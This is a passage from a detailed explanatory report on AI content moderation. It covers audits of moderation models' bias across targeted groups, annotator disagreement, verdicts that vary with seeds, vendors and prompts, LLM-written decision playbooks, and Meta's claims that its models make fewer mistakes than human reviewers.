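Those results may have more to do with film plots than with men. The researchers read 50 of each system's mistakes on the longer texts, and violence was the main theme for most systems. On the comments, most of the mistakes they read from OpenAI's service were about politics. A text that mentions white people is often part of an argument about race, and the formula compares it with all the other texts, many of which mention no group. The researchers accept that they can't blame the group's name alone, because the texts also differ in content.

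The high values for majority groups also don't cancel out the bias against minorities. When the team compared opposite groups on the comments, such as LGBT and straight people, the marginalised group generally fared worse, except in the comparison by race.

One of their datasets controls for content by putting different group names into the same short phrases. OpenAI had trained its service on phrases like these, and its suppression values on this dataset were at or near zero for most groups. The values were still 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people, so the training hadn't removed the association with terms for sexual orientation.

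The systems also flagged texts about different groups for different reasons. They tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about gay or straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful. Knowing this is more useful to a platform than an overall bias score, because the platform could, for instance, send posts about disability to a human reviewer when the only suspected violation is self-harm.

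### What newer audits add

Both audits mostly describe systems from 2024 or earlier, and some of those systems have changed or are disappearing. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) discusses the closure of Perspective, which had come closest to equal treatment in the speech-suppression audit. OpenAI has introduced a newer moderation model, but a newer model isn't always better on a particular kind of post. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested that model on fans' posts about romance games. Its accuracy on Reddit posts was 95%, yet it caught only 6% of the toxic ones. The test didn't compare error rates between targeted groups.

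*PersonaHate* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3's performance across groups. The model's F1 was 90% for texts about religion and 78% for texts about sexuality, and the lowest F1 for any subgroup was 64%, for straight people. F1 includes precision, which changes with prevalence, so part of the gap could come from different proportions of hate in the test texts. The false negative rate doesn't depend on prevalence, but Llama Guard still missed 27% of the hate in texts about sexuality and 15% in texts about religion.

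The clearest evidence about current models concerns hate against women. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four Chinese models on their matched HateCheck sentences. For each sentence, they compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of over 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. A third model had a smaller gap, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed almost none of the hate against women.

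The models' explanations suggest a reason for these errors. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but when "trans people" replaced "women", it classified the sentence as hate speech against a group. The same contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 sentences that Hy4 missed for women but caught for at least one other group.

The models' uneven results are partly defensible, because swapping the group names slightly changes the meaning of some sentences. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the trait, so a threat against "that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex. But this doesn't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which plainly attacks women as a group.

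Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gaps for women shrank only slightly, and the changes could be due to chance. It doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. For some of the new misses, the reason given in Hy4's output was that immigrants weren't on the list. A platform that adds a list of protected groups to its prompt should therefore test the groups it left out as well as those it included.

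The sentences were artificial and in English, and all four models came from Chinese developers, so the gap may not exist in the models that Meta or TikTok uses. But it shows that a model can have a high overall score despite a large difference between groups.

*When to Invoke* (2026) proposes a remedy that requires no retraining. Its method is to find posts on which a model's verdict is likely to depend on the group, and give them an extra assessment. It also measures how inconsistent the verdicts are across groups. But consistency alone isn't enough, because a model that missed the same hateful sentence for all seven groups would be perfectly consistent.

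Audits need repeating whenever a company changes its model, and queries cost money. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer queries. It trains two small stand-in models that both match the audited system's answers so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the posts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until their estimates of the gap are close enough. In a test on hate speech, this took an average of 144 queries to estimate the gap in AUC to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling. The researchers had built a large bias into the system they tested, so a smaller, natural bias might take more queries to measure.

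### When people disagree about the right answer

Every error rate in these audits depends on the labels people gave the posts. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the services' supposed mistakes and often doubted the labels. They thought 10% of the OpenAI service's false positives in the sample were hateful and were unsure about another 13%. They considered 12% of its false negatives in the sample harmless and were unsure about another 18%.

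*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels, so the labellers disagreed only about how bad those posts were.

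That boundary can greatly change a false positive rate. Suppose a system removes 100 posts, and annotators had labeled 60 of them hateful, 30 offensive and 10 normal by majority vote. The system has made 10 mistakes if the platform bans both hateful and offensive posts, but 40 if it bans only hateful ones.

The published accuracy figures suggest that Hartmann's team counted offensive posts in HateXplain as hateful. If so, OpenAI's 41.1% false positive rate is for posts that most annotators considered normal. A platform that allows posts that are offensive but not hateful could have even more false positives.

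The annotators don't seem to have been careless, since most pairs who chose different labels for these posts were reacting to much the same words but judging them differently. Annotators had also marked the words that led to their decisions, and Muhumuza's team found substantial overlap in 73% of these pairs. Classifiers the team trained on the data were right on about 80% of the posts annotators agreed on, but only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. Training on the full spread of labels, or on each annotator's labels separately, didn't fix this.

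Majority voting among annotators can work against the group that a post attacks. If one disabled person and two non-disabled people label a post about disability, the two can outvote the person it affects. An audit would then count removing the post as a false positive, even if most disabled people would want it removed. Choosing annotators from the targeted group would help, but it exposes them to more abuse, and they won't always agree either, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs.

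Labels can also vary with annotators' political views. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post as hate speech. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a post was hate speech 91% of the time, but their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32. When most posts are clearly not hate speech, annotators can agree on nearly all of the clear cases and still disagree about many of the others.

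Some researchers now use language models to supply the labels. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) had GPT-5 mini relabel 7,838 texts that people had already labelled, and its labels differed from theirs on 13.6% of the texts. In 748 cases it labelled a text hateful that people had considered harmless, and the reverse happened 270 times. An audit that relied on the model's labels would undercount the false positives of a moderation model that was too strict in the same way.

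## Different models and prompts, different verdicts

A company can write a sensible rule, choose an accurate model and still get arbitrary verdicts on some posts. A verdict is *arbitrary* when it depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the post or the rule, such as which vendor supplied the model, which training run the company kept, or how an employee worded the prompt.

Take two invented models that judge the same 1,000 posts:

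| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 840 | 60 |
| Model A wrong | 60 | 40 |

The two models are each right on 900 posts but disagree on 120. A company that looks only at accuracy could pick either model, but whether those 120 posts stay up depends on its choice. Accuracy doesn't show this because it measures how many posts a model gets wrong, not which ones.

Arbitrariness is also different from bias. If the 120 disputed posts came equally from every group, the verdicts would be arbitrary even if neither model was biased. If every model on the market removed harmless posts in African American English, the verdicts would be biased but not arbitrary, since choosing another model would not have changed them. Both problems can occur together, as with the four models that Wang and Song tested, which had similar overall accuracy but differed in which groups' hate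 they missed.

### Changing only the random seed

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how much chance affects the result of training. They trained a small language model 40 times on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly coded, machine-written hate. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that did worse than a published model of the same design. A company would have had little reason to prefer any one of the remaining 35.

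The researchers calculated two figures:

> arbitrariness = texts on which any two versions disagree / all texts

> pairwise disagreement = the chance that two versions picked at random disagree on a text

Across four datasets, arbitrariness was 34.2% and pairwise disagreement was 8.3%. For a second model, of which the team kept 16 versions, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

The 34% figure makes the disagreement seem worse than it is, because a text counts even if only one of the 35 versions disagrees with the rest. The figure can therefore only rise as researchers add more versions. Gomez and colleagues compare the models to a judge who flips a coin, but on an average disputed text, about 30 of the 35 versions gave the same verdict. For a company that trains a single model, the more useful figure is 8.3%, the share of texts (about one in 12) that would have received the opposite verdict with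 a different seed.

The rate on ordinary posts would probably be lower, because the team deliberately chose difficult datasets. On three of the four, the published model was right on only 58% to 68% of texts.

Versions of the same model disagreed more often on some subjects than others. At least two versions of the first model disagreed on 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men. Versions of the second model disagreed on racist texts more than twice as often as on texts attacking women or men. The team also suggests that coded hate leads to more arbitrary verdicts, but the evidence is weak. The texts in ToxiGen are mostly coded, yet it had the lowest arbitrariness of the four datasets, though this may be because the first model trained on it.

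The researchers then tested whether the models were only reproducing disagreements among people, using two datasets that record each annotator's label. The versions disagreed more on texts that had divided the annotators, but they also disagreed on texts that the annotators had labelled unanimously. The training process had therefore introduced disagreement about cases that people found clear.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models. One of the datasets had about three annotators per comment, according to Paschalides and colleagues, and three people are much more likely to be unanimous than 35 models. If 35 people had read each comment, some of the "clear" cases would have had a dissenter too.

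### Seven systems and the same sentences

Most platforms that buy a model choose between vendors rather than between random seeds. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences they generated from templates. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of 55 hateful phrases. Most also had an ending that incited hostility, from a mild suggestion to a specific call to harm people. About 958,500 sentences were hateful, and the rest were positive or neutral.

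The systems were Perspective, the moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The researchers asked the general-purpose models for a score and a yes-or-no verdict and deliberately gave them no definition of hate speech.

Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems were most consistent on sexual orientation, gender and race, and least consistent on education, class and shared interests. Mistral's service gave sentences about "woke people" an average of 0.943, while OpenAI's gave the same sentences 0.417. For sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.588 to 0.970.

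Some of this variation is harmless. Few platforms have rules that protect people because of their education or hobbies, so the systems had no common rule to apply. The same score also means different things in different systems. OpenAI's service, which seems to have a threshold of about 0.40, would classify a sentence that scores 0.5 as hate speech, but Mistral's, with a threshold that seems to be about 0.63, would not.

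Fasching and Lelkes compared each general-purpose model's scores with its yes-or-no verdicts to estimate the score at which it switched to "yes". They found that this threshold varied with the group. For sentences with certain slurs, Claude's threshold was effectively zero, so it classified nearly all of those sentences as hate speech.

The systems disagreed most sharply about slurs in positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was one for Black people, Claude scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude and Mistral's service seemed to count a slur as harmful regardless of the rest of the sentence, while other systems gave more weight to the positive meaning. Similarly, positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members scored above 0.99 with Mistral's service and 0.03 with OpenAI's.

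A platform that bans slurs outright needs the first approach, and one that bans only attacks on people needs the second. A platform that forbids praise for hate groups would want the sentences about the Klan removed, even though they attack nobody. But a company that chooses a vendor on price will get one of these rules without having chosen it. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes objects that private companies decide what people may say "without any consistent standard".

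The test used artificial sentences, and its exact scores are out of date because newer models have replaced most of these systems. It also did not show how much the systems would have agreed if they had all received the same definition.

### Why a written rule does not settle the verdict

Giving every model the same detailed rules helps. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, varying how much of Bluesky's policy the prompt included. On a random sample, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Between 95% and 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same however much of the policy it received.

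Those two findings are compatible. Suppose a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts given a short policy, but only 40 of those 80 given the full one. Then 96% of its verdicts stay the same, but half of the posts it flagged under the short policy are not flagged under the full one.

The choice of vendor still mattered when every model had the full policy. About 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts broke the rules. Based on the published precision and recall, Google's Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 15 of the others and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 35. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, usually agreed, but Gemma often labelled posts "rude" that Qwen labelled safe. When the researchers asked for reasons, Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. That policy was about 3,000 words long. Meta's is about 26,000, which leaves far more room for two models to rely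 on different passages.

Neumann and colleagues give two reasons why a written rule can't determine a model's behaviour. The first is that a platform's rule is only one layer in what they call a "prompt stack". The model developer's instructions take priority over those of a business that uses the model, which take priority over a user's. In the football forum example, the forum allows "We are going to murder Leeds on Saturday." If the developer has told the model to treat every mention of killing as dangerous, that may override the forum's rule, and the forum's staff may never see the developer's instruction.

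The other reason is that an instruction makes some outputs more likely without guaranteeing any. Neumann and colleagues base this claim on earlier research and don't test it, but several experiments from 2026 support it.

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, had more than 20 models judge the same texts under different sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews banned insults in general, while those for live chat about video games allowed most of them. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the gaming rules. The researchers think models' safety training can override a rule that permits offensive language. But part of the drop occurs simply because the gaming rules ban less, and precision falls when violations are rarer.

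A more direct test is to change the question and see whether the answer changes. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to judge each text separately for offensive wording, hostile intent and usable instructions for causing harm. A polite, neutral guide to making a weapon should be flagged only for its instructions. But the models often gave the same verdict on intent and instructions when the correct answers differed.

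A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most hostile comments. On one set of news comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on hostile intent were 92% accurate, but it caught only 25% of the comments that had such intent. Its accuracy was high because most comments had none. The study took its correct answers from a formula applied to another model's ratings. On a dataset with existing labels, the formula's answers matched those labels between 70% and 86% of the time, so some of Gemini's apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts.

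Paschalides and colleagues tested how including a definition of hate speech in the prompt affects a model's verdicts. They ran seven systems on four datasets, with and without each dataset's own definition. Across the 28 comparisons, agreement with the dataset's labels improved significantly in eight, worsened significantly in eight and showed no clear change in 12. Even CoPE, the small model built to follow any policy, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets with the definition. Chance and Chang's definitions of reclaimed slurs also improved some models' performance and worsened that of others.

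A model's overall score can stay almost the same while many of its verdicts change. When one small Qwen model received a definition, nearly a fifth of its verdicts on one dataset changed, but its macro-F1 moved by less than a point because the new mistakes roughly cancelled out the corrections. A company that rewords a rule and checks only the overall score could reverse thousands of decisions without noticing.

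These results don't prove that the models failed to apply the definitions, because the people who labelled the datasets may not have applied them either. The comparison also left out the study's two strongest models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Guard models can be even less responsive to a written rule. In the Bluesky test, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was based on. Giving it the full policy didn't close the gap.

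Neumann and colleagues recommend that platforms test how much small changes in a prompt alter the verdicts, and that they use models only to assist human decisions. They also warn that volunteer moderators might start to write rules that a model can apply instead of the rules their community wants.

### Decision playbooks

If a short policy leaves too many cases open, a platform can add instructions for those cases. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026), published in November, describes a way to do this automatically. The method, LEDGER, adds a *decision playbook*, a list of about ten rules for difficult cases, without changing the official policy or the model.

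The method starts by running the model with only the policy on a few hundred posts that people have already labelled. A stronger model then analyzes the mistakes and drafts rules to prevent them. Each rule includes a limit on its use, as in this invented example: "Label a post normal if it quotes an insult in order to report it, but not if the author adds approval." Within each section of the policy, the model checks exceptions like this one before the rules that define violations.

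The model must also name the rule behind each verdict, so the software can count how many mistakes each rule fixes and how many it introduces. The software then keeps reliable rules, rewrites doubtful ones, and deletes useless or harmful ones.

Badhe and Tiwari tested the result on new posts from two of the datasets described earlier, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge:

| | Policy only | With playbook |
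|---|---|---|
| HateXplain: accuracy | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| HateXplain: non-hateful posts about tracked groups labelled hateful | 40.9% | 16.8% |
| SBIC: accuracy | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| SBIC: non-hateful posts about tracked groups labelled hateful | 7.4% | 18.5% |

The playbook greatly improved results on HateXplain, correcting 79 wrong verdicts, though it also made 37 correct ones wrong. On SBIC, the false positive rate more than doubled, but only from two posts to five out of 27, so the rise could be chance. Still, a rise is to be expected, because most of the original mistakes on SBIC were missed hate and the method therefore wrote more rules for catching it. The paper's summary mentions the fall in the false positive rate but not this rise.

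The playbook for HateXplain also helped two other models that had not been used to create it. But even with the same policy and playbook, the false positive rate for posts about the tracked groups varied widely by model. It was 16.8% with Gemini Flash-Lite, 26.3% with GLM-5.2 and 33.6% with Gemma 4.

The results also depended on which model wrote the playbook. The table shows results with a playbook written by Gemini 4 Argon. With one written by Claude Opus 5.5, Flash-Lite's false positive rate on HateXplain was 26.3%. For non-hateful posts in the dataset's "African" category, the rate was 34.8% with Argon's playbook and 60.9% with Opus's, no better than the rate with the policy alone. There were only 23 such posts, but a platform that adopts this method would also need to test its choice of model for writing the playbook.

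A playbook has an advantage over a random seed because people can read and debate it. If a rule treats a dialect unfairly, someone can find the wording responsible and change it. But as with a model's other explanations, the rule given for a verdict may not be its real cause.

Platforms could also show the model past decisions on similar posts as precedents. Majumdar and colleagues found that this worked about as well as detailed rules but cost roughly three times as much with commercial models.

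### Whether arbitrary verdicts wrong people

The moral case against arbitrary moderation starts with a simple argument:

Platforms should treat like cases alike. Those that use language models to judge posts don't, so they wrong the people they judge.

Two posts are alike in this sense if no difference between them matters under the rule. The argument works well when one platform changes its model. If the platform removes a joke on Monday, switches models on Tuesday and allows the same joke on Wednesday, it has treated like cases differently under the same rule.

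The argument is weaker when two platforms disagree, because they are entitled to have different rules. It is even weaker against the models in the seed experiment. A company would use only one of the 35 versions, and that version could give identical posts the same verdict. Nobody who posted the same thing would then be treated better than the person whose post was removed.

Gomez and colleagues therefore need a premise beyond the first, and they take it from human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on expression only if the law provides for them and they are necessary. They argue that if another random seed would have spared a post, chance rather than a rule decided its removal. They think this wrongs the person who wrote the post even when the verdict is correct. They accept that the treaty binds states and doesn't directly bind companies.

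The claim about correct verdicts goes too far. A man whose post is removed for threatening his neighbour has little to complain about, even if another version of the model would have missed the threat, because the rule is a good reason to remove it. Someone whose permitted post is removed does have a complaint, but mainly that the verdict was wrong.

Arbitrariness matters most when the rule doesn't clearly settle the case, as with the Bluesky posts that one model labeled rude and another labeled safe. If a user asks why their post came down and a similar one didn't, the company has no good answer. Arbitrariness also makes a wrongful removal harder to excuse, because the company could have run a second model and found that the case was doubtful.

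Human moderators disagree too. HateXplain's annotators disagreed on nearly half of its posts, and the fate of a borderline post has always depended partly on who reviewed it. Replacing models with people therefore wouldn't end arbitrary verdicts. But such verdicts can wrong people whether they come from a model or a strict moderator, and companies have less excuse for them with models. They can rerun 10,000 old posts with five versions of a prompt to find the unstable verdicts, whereas having five moderators read each post would be slow and expensive.

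Another objection is that consistency could make things worse. If every platform used the same model, they would all treat like cases alike, but they would also all make the same mistakes. Suppose five platforms each wrongly remove 2% of permitted posts. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five remove a given permitted post is about three in a billion. If they share a model and a policy, it is one in 50. The average number of wrongful removals is the same in both cases, but with a shared model, someone whose post is wrongly removed from one platform would lose it on the other four as well.

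Gomez and colleagues draw on the work of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision is usually not a moral problem, but that arbitrariness becomes a serious wrong when the same or similar systems shut a person out of many opportunities.

This is a strong objection to using one model everywhere, but the first premise requires only that each platform apply its own rules consistently. Platforms can do that with different models, so someone wrongly silenced on one platform could still speak on another.

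Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and retraining the same model adds little variety. On SBIC, the published model in the seed experiment was wrong on about 36% of texts, but two retrained versions disagreed on less than 9%. If the versions were about as accurate as the published model, any two of them shared nearly nine-tenths of their mistakes. A majority vote among all 35 versions would make the verdicts more stable but leave most of those mistakes in place.

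Models from different vendors seem to vary more, though they can share faults. All five commercial services in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues gave sentences higher scores when they mentioned LGBTQ people. A company that owns several platforms can also spread one model's mistakes across them. If Meta uses Muse Spark on both Facebook and Instagram, it may misread the same harmless post on both.

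## The argument that models make fewer mistakes than people

A company whose models give biased or arbitrary verdicts can answer that its human reviewers were worse. The best case for automation goes roughly like this:

1. Language models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers.
2. They work faster, so fewer people see harmful posts.
3. They can read more languages than a company's reviewers can.
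4. They spare people from looking at traumatic material all day.
5. So platforms should use language models to judge posts.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that models are more accurate than people. If they made more mistakes, their speed would only spread those mistakes to more posts. The argument also assumes that a platform has to choose between models and people, but it could use both. A model that makes fewer mistakes than the average reviewer might still make more than a model and a reviewer working together.

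### Meta's evidence

In November 2026, Meta told the *Guardian* that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations, as Harrison Dupré reports. Moving a threshold can't reduce both mistaken enforcement and missed violations, so taken together, the figures imply that the new systems must be better at telling violations from permitted posts, at least on the posts in the test.

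The gain is still modest. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 910 of them correctly and 90 wrongly. A system that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer mistakes would remove 1,001 posts correctly and 78 wrongly. That is 91 more correct removals and 12 fewer wrongful ones, which is worth having, but 78 permitted posts still come down. (This reads "mistakes" as wrongful removals. Meta didn't define the word.)

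In March 2026, Meta reported in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, and that their error rate was over 60% lower. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports of accounts impersonating celebrities fell by 80%. Meta also credited one system with a 7% drop in views of advertisements that contained scams or other serious violations.

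Some of these numbers are little evidence of accuracy. The 5,000 scam attempts are successes, and to judge the system we would also need to know how many honest messages it blocked. The list also leaves out hate speech and harassment. Scams have clues that don't depend on anyone's identity or tone, such as the odd web address and very low prices that exposed a fake sporting goods shop. A model that is excellent at spotting such clues can still misread a reclaimed slur.

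Meta's regular enforcement figures may be better evidence, because they cover the live platforms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at the end of June at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta had put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By June, language models had reportedly taken over about half of the review queue without a visible fall in precision. Meta also credits them with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from about 0.10% to about 0.07%.

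So the switch probably did not severely reduce Meta's accuracy right away. But the precision figures combine many rules, languages and enforcement methods, and they end five months before Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* about wrongful removals.

### Who decides what a mistake is

To count mistakes, somebody has to supply the right answer for each post. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted on and has people label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. Meta accepts that labellers sometimes make mistakes and that the samples don't yet cover every kind of enforcement.

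A mistake in this sense is a decision that Meta's labellers disagree with. If a reviewer and a labeller both misread "He be playing too much" as an insult, the removal counts as correct. A removal also counts as correct if it follows a bad rule.

Meta hasn't disclosed who labelled the posts behind the 13% figure or which reviewers the models beat. In March, it said that before deploying a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". Perhaps those reviewers supplied the answers counted as correct, and the models were compared with ordinary reviewers. The result would then mean that the models agree with Meta's experts more often than its ordinary reviewers do. That would be useful to know, but the models would also miss anything the experts tend to miss.

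The comparison also depends on the human reviewers' language skills and working conditions. A reviewer who reads the language well and has two minutes per post will do better than one guessing at a dialect in ten seconds. If Meta tested its models against teams that had just lost half their staff, the comparison made the models look better than it should have.

Meta's models also learned from reviewers' past decisions, which should help them in any test that reviewers mark. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) points out that the company has fewer and fewer of these reviewers. Meta will therefore have fewer new human decisions to train on when its rules or its users' slang change.

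People often disagree about the right answer for some posts. When Majumdar and colleagues had people judge Bluesky posts on which two models had disagreed, agreement among the judges was low (kappa = 0.27). On such posts, a model that is scored as making fewer mistakes than people may just agree more often with the people whose labels were treated as correct.

### What an average can conceal

Take an invented test on 1,000 posts, in which reviewers get 10% wrong in each of two languages:

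| | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 posts in English | 90 | 63 |
| 100 posts in Swahili | 10 | 24 |
| All 1,000 posts | 100 | 87 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, the same as Meta's figure. Its error rate in Swahili is 24%, more than twice the reviewers' rate. A company that saw only the bottom row would replace the reviewers in both languages.

Nobody outside Meta knows whether its results look like this, because the company hasn't broken the 13% down by language or by group. The reverse is also possible, because the model's biggest gains might be in small languages where reviewers couldn't read the dialect, as some in Kenya couldn't. But the employees who spoke to the *Guardian* thought the systems were weakest outside English, and Sabadin and colleagues found that open systems usually did worse than a native speaker. Those are reasons to ask for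 the breakdown before accepting that wider language coverage is a benefit.

A single score can also hide which kind of mistake a model makes. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models as moderators, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a competitive overall score but missed nearly a fifth of the harmful content, while Llama 3.1 tended to flag everything. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) report separate results for violating and permitted posts because a model that clears almost everything can match the accuracy of one that flags indiscriminately.

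### Independent comparisons

One of the most direct comparisons with professional reviewers favours the people. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in about a dozen languages. The videos fell into three categories that advertisers may want to avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether it featured alcohol. These are the results for the reviewers and three of the models:

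| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash found as many of the risky videos as the reviewers did. But judging by the published figures, it wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the safe videos, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. GPT-4o wrongly flagged fewer safe videos than Gemini but missed over a third of the videos about death, injury and war.

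Single words caused some of the errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama classified a video about a lawn care company, titled "grass dealer", as drug content. All six models did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction.

The human lead is probably exaggerated, though. The reviewers produced the labels, and a senior colleague checked only a sample of them. The reviewers' score therefore measures how often that colleague agreed with them, and any human mistake that nobody caught counted against the models. In one case, a reviewer failed to class a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as death and injury. All six models got it right, and the senior colleague corrected the label. If the colleague hadn't checked that video, all six models would have been marked wrong.

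The four researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. The models they tested are well out of date, and deciding whether a video features alcohol is a different job from deciding whether a joke is hateful, so the study doesn't refute Meta's claim about its 2026 systems. But it does show that models are much cheaper than reviewers, who cost about 65 cents a video, compared with about two cents for the cheaper Gemini model. That saving would tempt a company even if the model were somewhat worse.

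In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied moderators' real decisions, using five years of public logs from 24 Reddit communities with 4.3 million approvals and removals. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators took opposite actions. Many of these disputes depended on the user's intent, as with trolling.

The team then tested language models on a balanced set of 24,000 cases, treating the moderators' final action as the right answer. The models did worse on the disputed cases than on the rest, and they agreed with the moderators more consistently on removals than on approvals. If that holds elsewhere, a model that replaces a moderator will be least reliable when the moderator would have restored a post.

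The logs also include cases where people overruled bots. When a bot acted first in a dispute, its first action was a removal 95% of the time, and a human approval usually followed. Disputes include only the bot decisions that somebody reversed, so the 95% isn't the bots' error rate. The logs stop in November 2022, and many of the bots were simple word filters. Most of the communities were political or otherwise controversial, so the one-in-seven figure is probably higher than it would be for Reddit as a whole.

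Posts that are hard for people to judge seem to be hard for models too. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a policy like X's. Six reasoning models did the same task. The time people took and the amount of text the models generated before answering varied with difficulty in similar ways. The participants weren't trained moderators, and choosing the worse of two posts is easier than deciding whether to remove one. But if the same posts are hard for both, replacing people with models won't eliminate the close cases.

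### One in a thousand or one in ten

Meta's best-known accuracy claim gives mistaken removals as a share of all content rather than of removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted on Facebook and Instagram, and its mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of all items. According to the same report, about one in ten removals was a mistake.

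These figures are compatible because they have different denominators:

> wrongful removals as a share of all content = share of content removed × share of removals that are wrong

If a platform removes 1% of its content and 10% of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.1% of its content. With 200 billion items, that would be 2 billion removals and 200 million mistakes. Meta's real totals may be much lower, since "less than 1%" and "less than 0.1%" are upper limits.

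TikTok's figures can be presented in the same two ways. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* says that TikTok removed 204.5 million videos, about 0.7% of uploads, and later reinstated nearly 9 million of them. The reinstated videos were 4.4% of removals but only 0.03% of uploads. The true share of mistakes is probably higher, because many people never appeal.

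Because nearly all content is permitted, the 0.1% figure is close to Meta's overall false positive rate. But a typical post is something like a photograph of lunch, which no moderator would consider removing. More posts like that would lower the percentage without reducing the number of posts wrongly removed. People who respond to hate speech, reclaim slurs or report on violence write posts that come much closer to breaking the rules, and Meta gives no separate figure for them.

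Meta can also reduce its mistakes by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that mistaken removals fell by half between late 2024 and mid-2025, after Meta relaxed its rules and enforcement. Total removals in areas such as hate and bullying fell by as much as 50%. If a company halves its removals and the same share are wrong, it halves its mistakes without judging posts any better.

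Meta replies that the prevalence of violations stayed largely the same in most areas, so the posts it stopped removing can't have mattered much. But prevalence is hard to measure, because the measurement also depends on labels. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. If training can change the figure that much, small changes in it are weak evidence about the platform itself.

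Meta also said in that report that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models enforce the rules and check the results, both may miss the same coded hate, and the published figure would then be too low.

### When violations are rare

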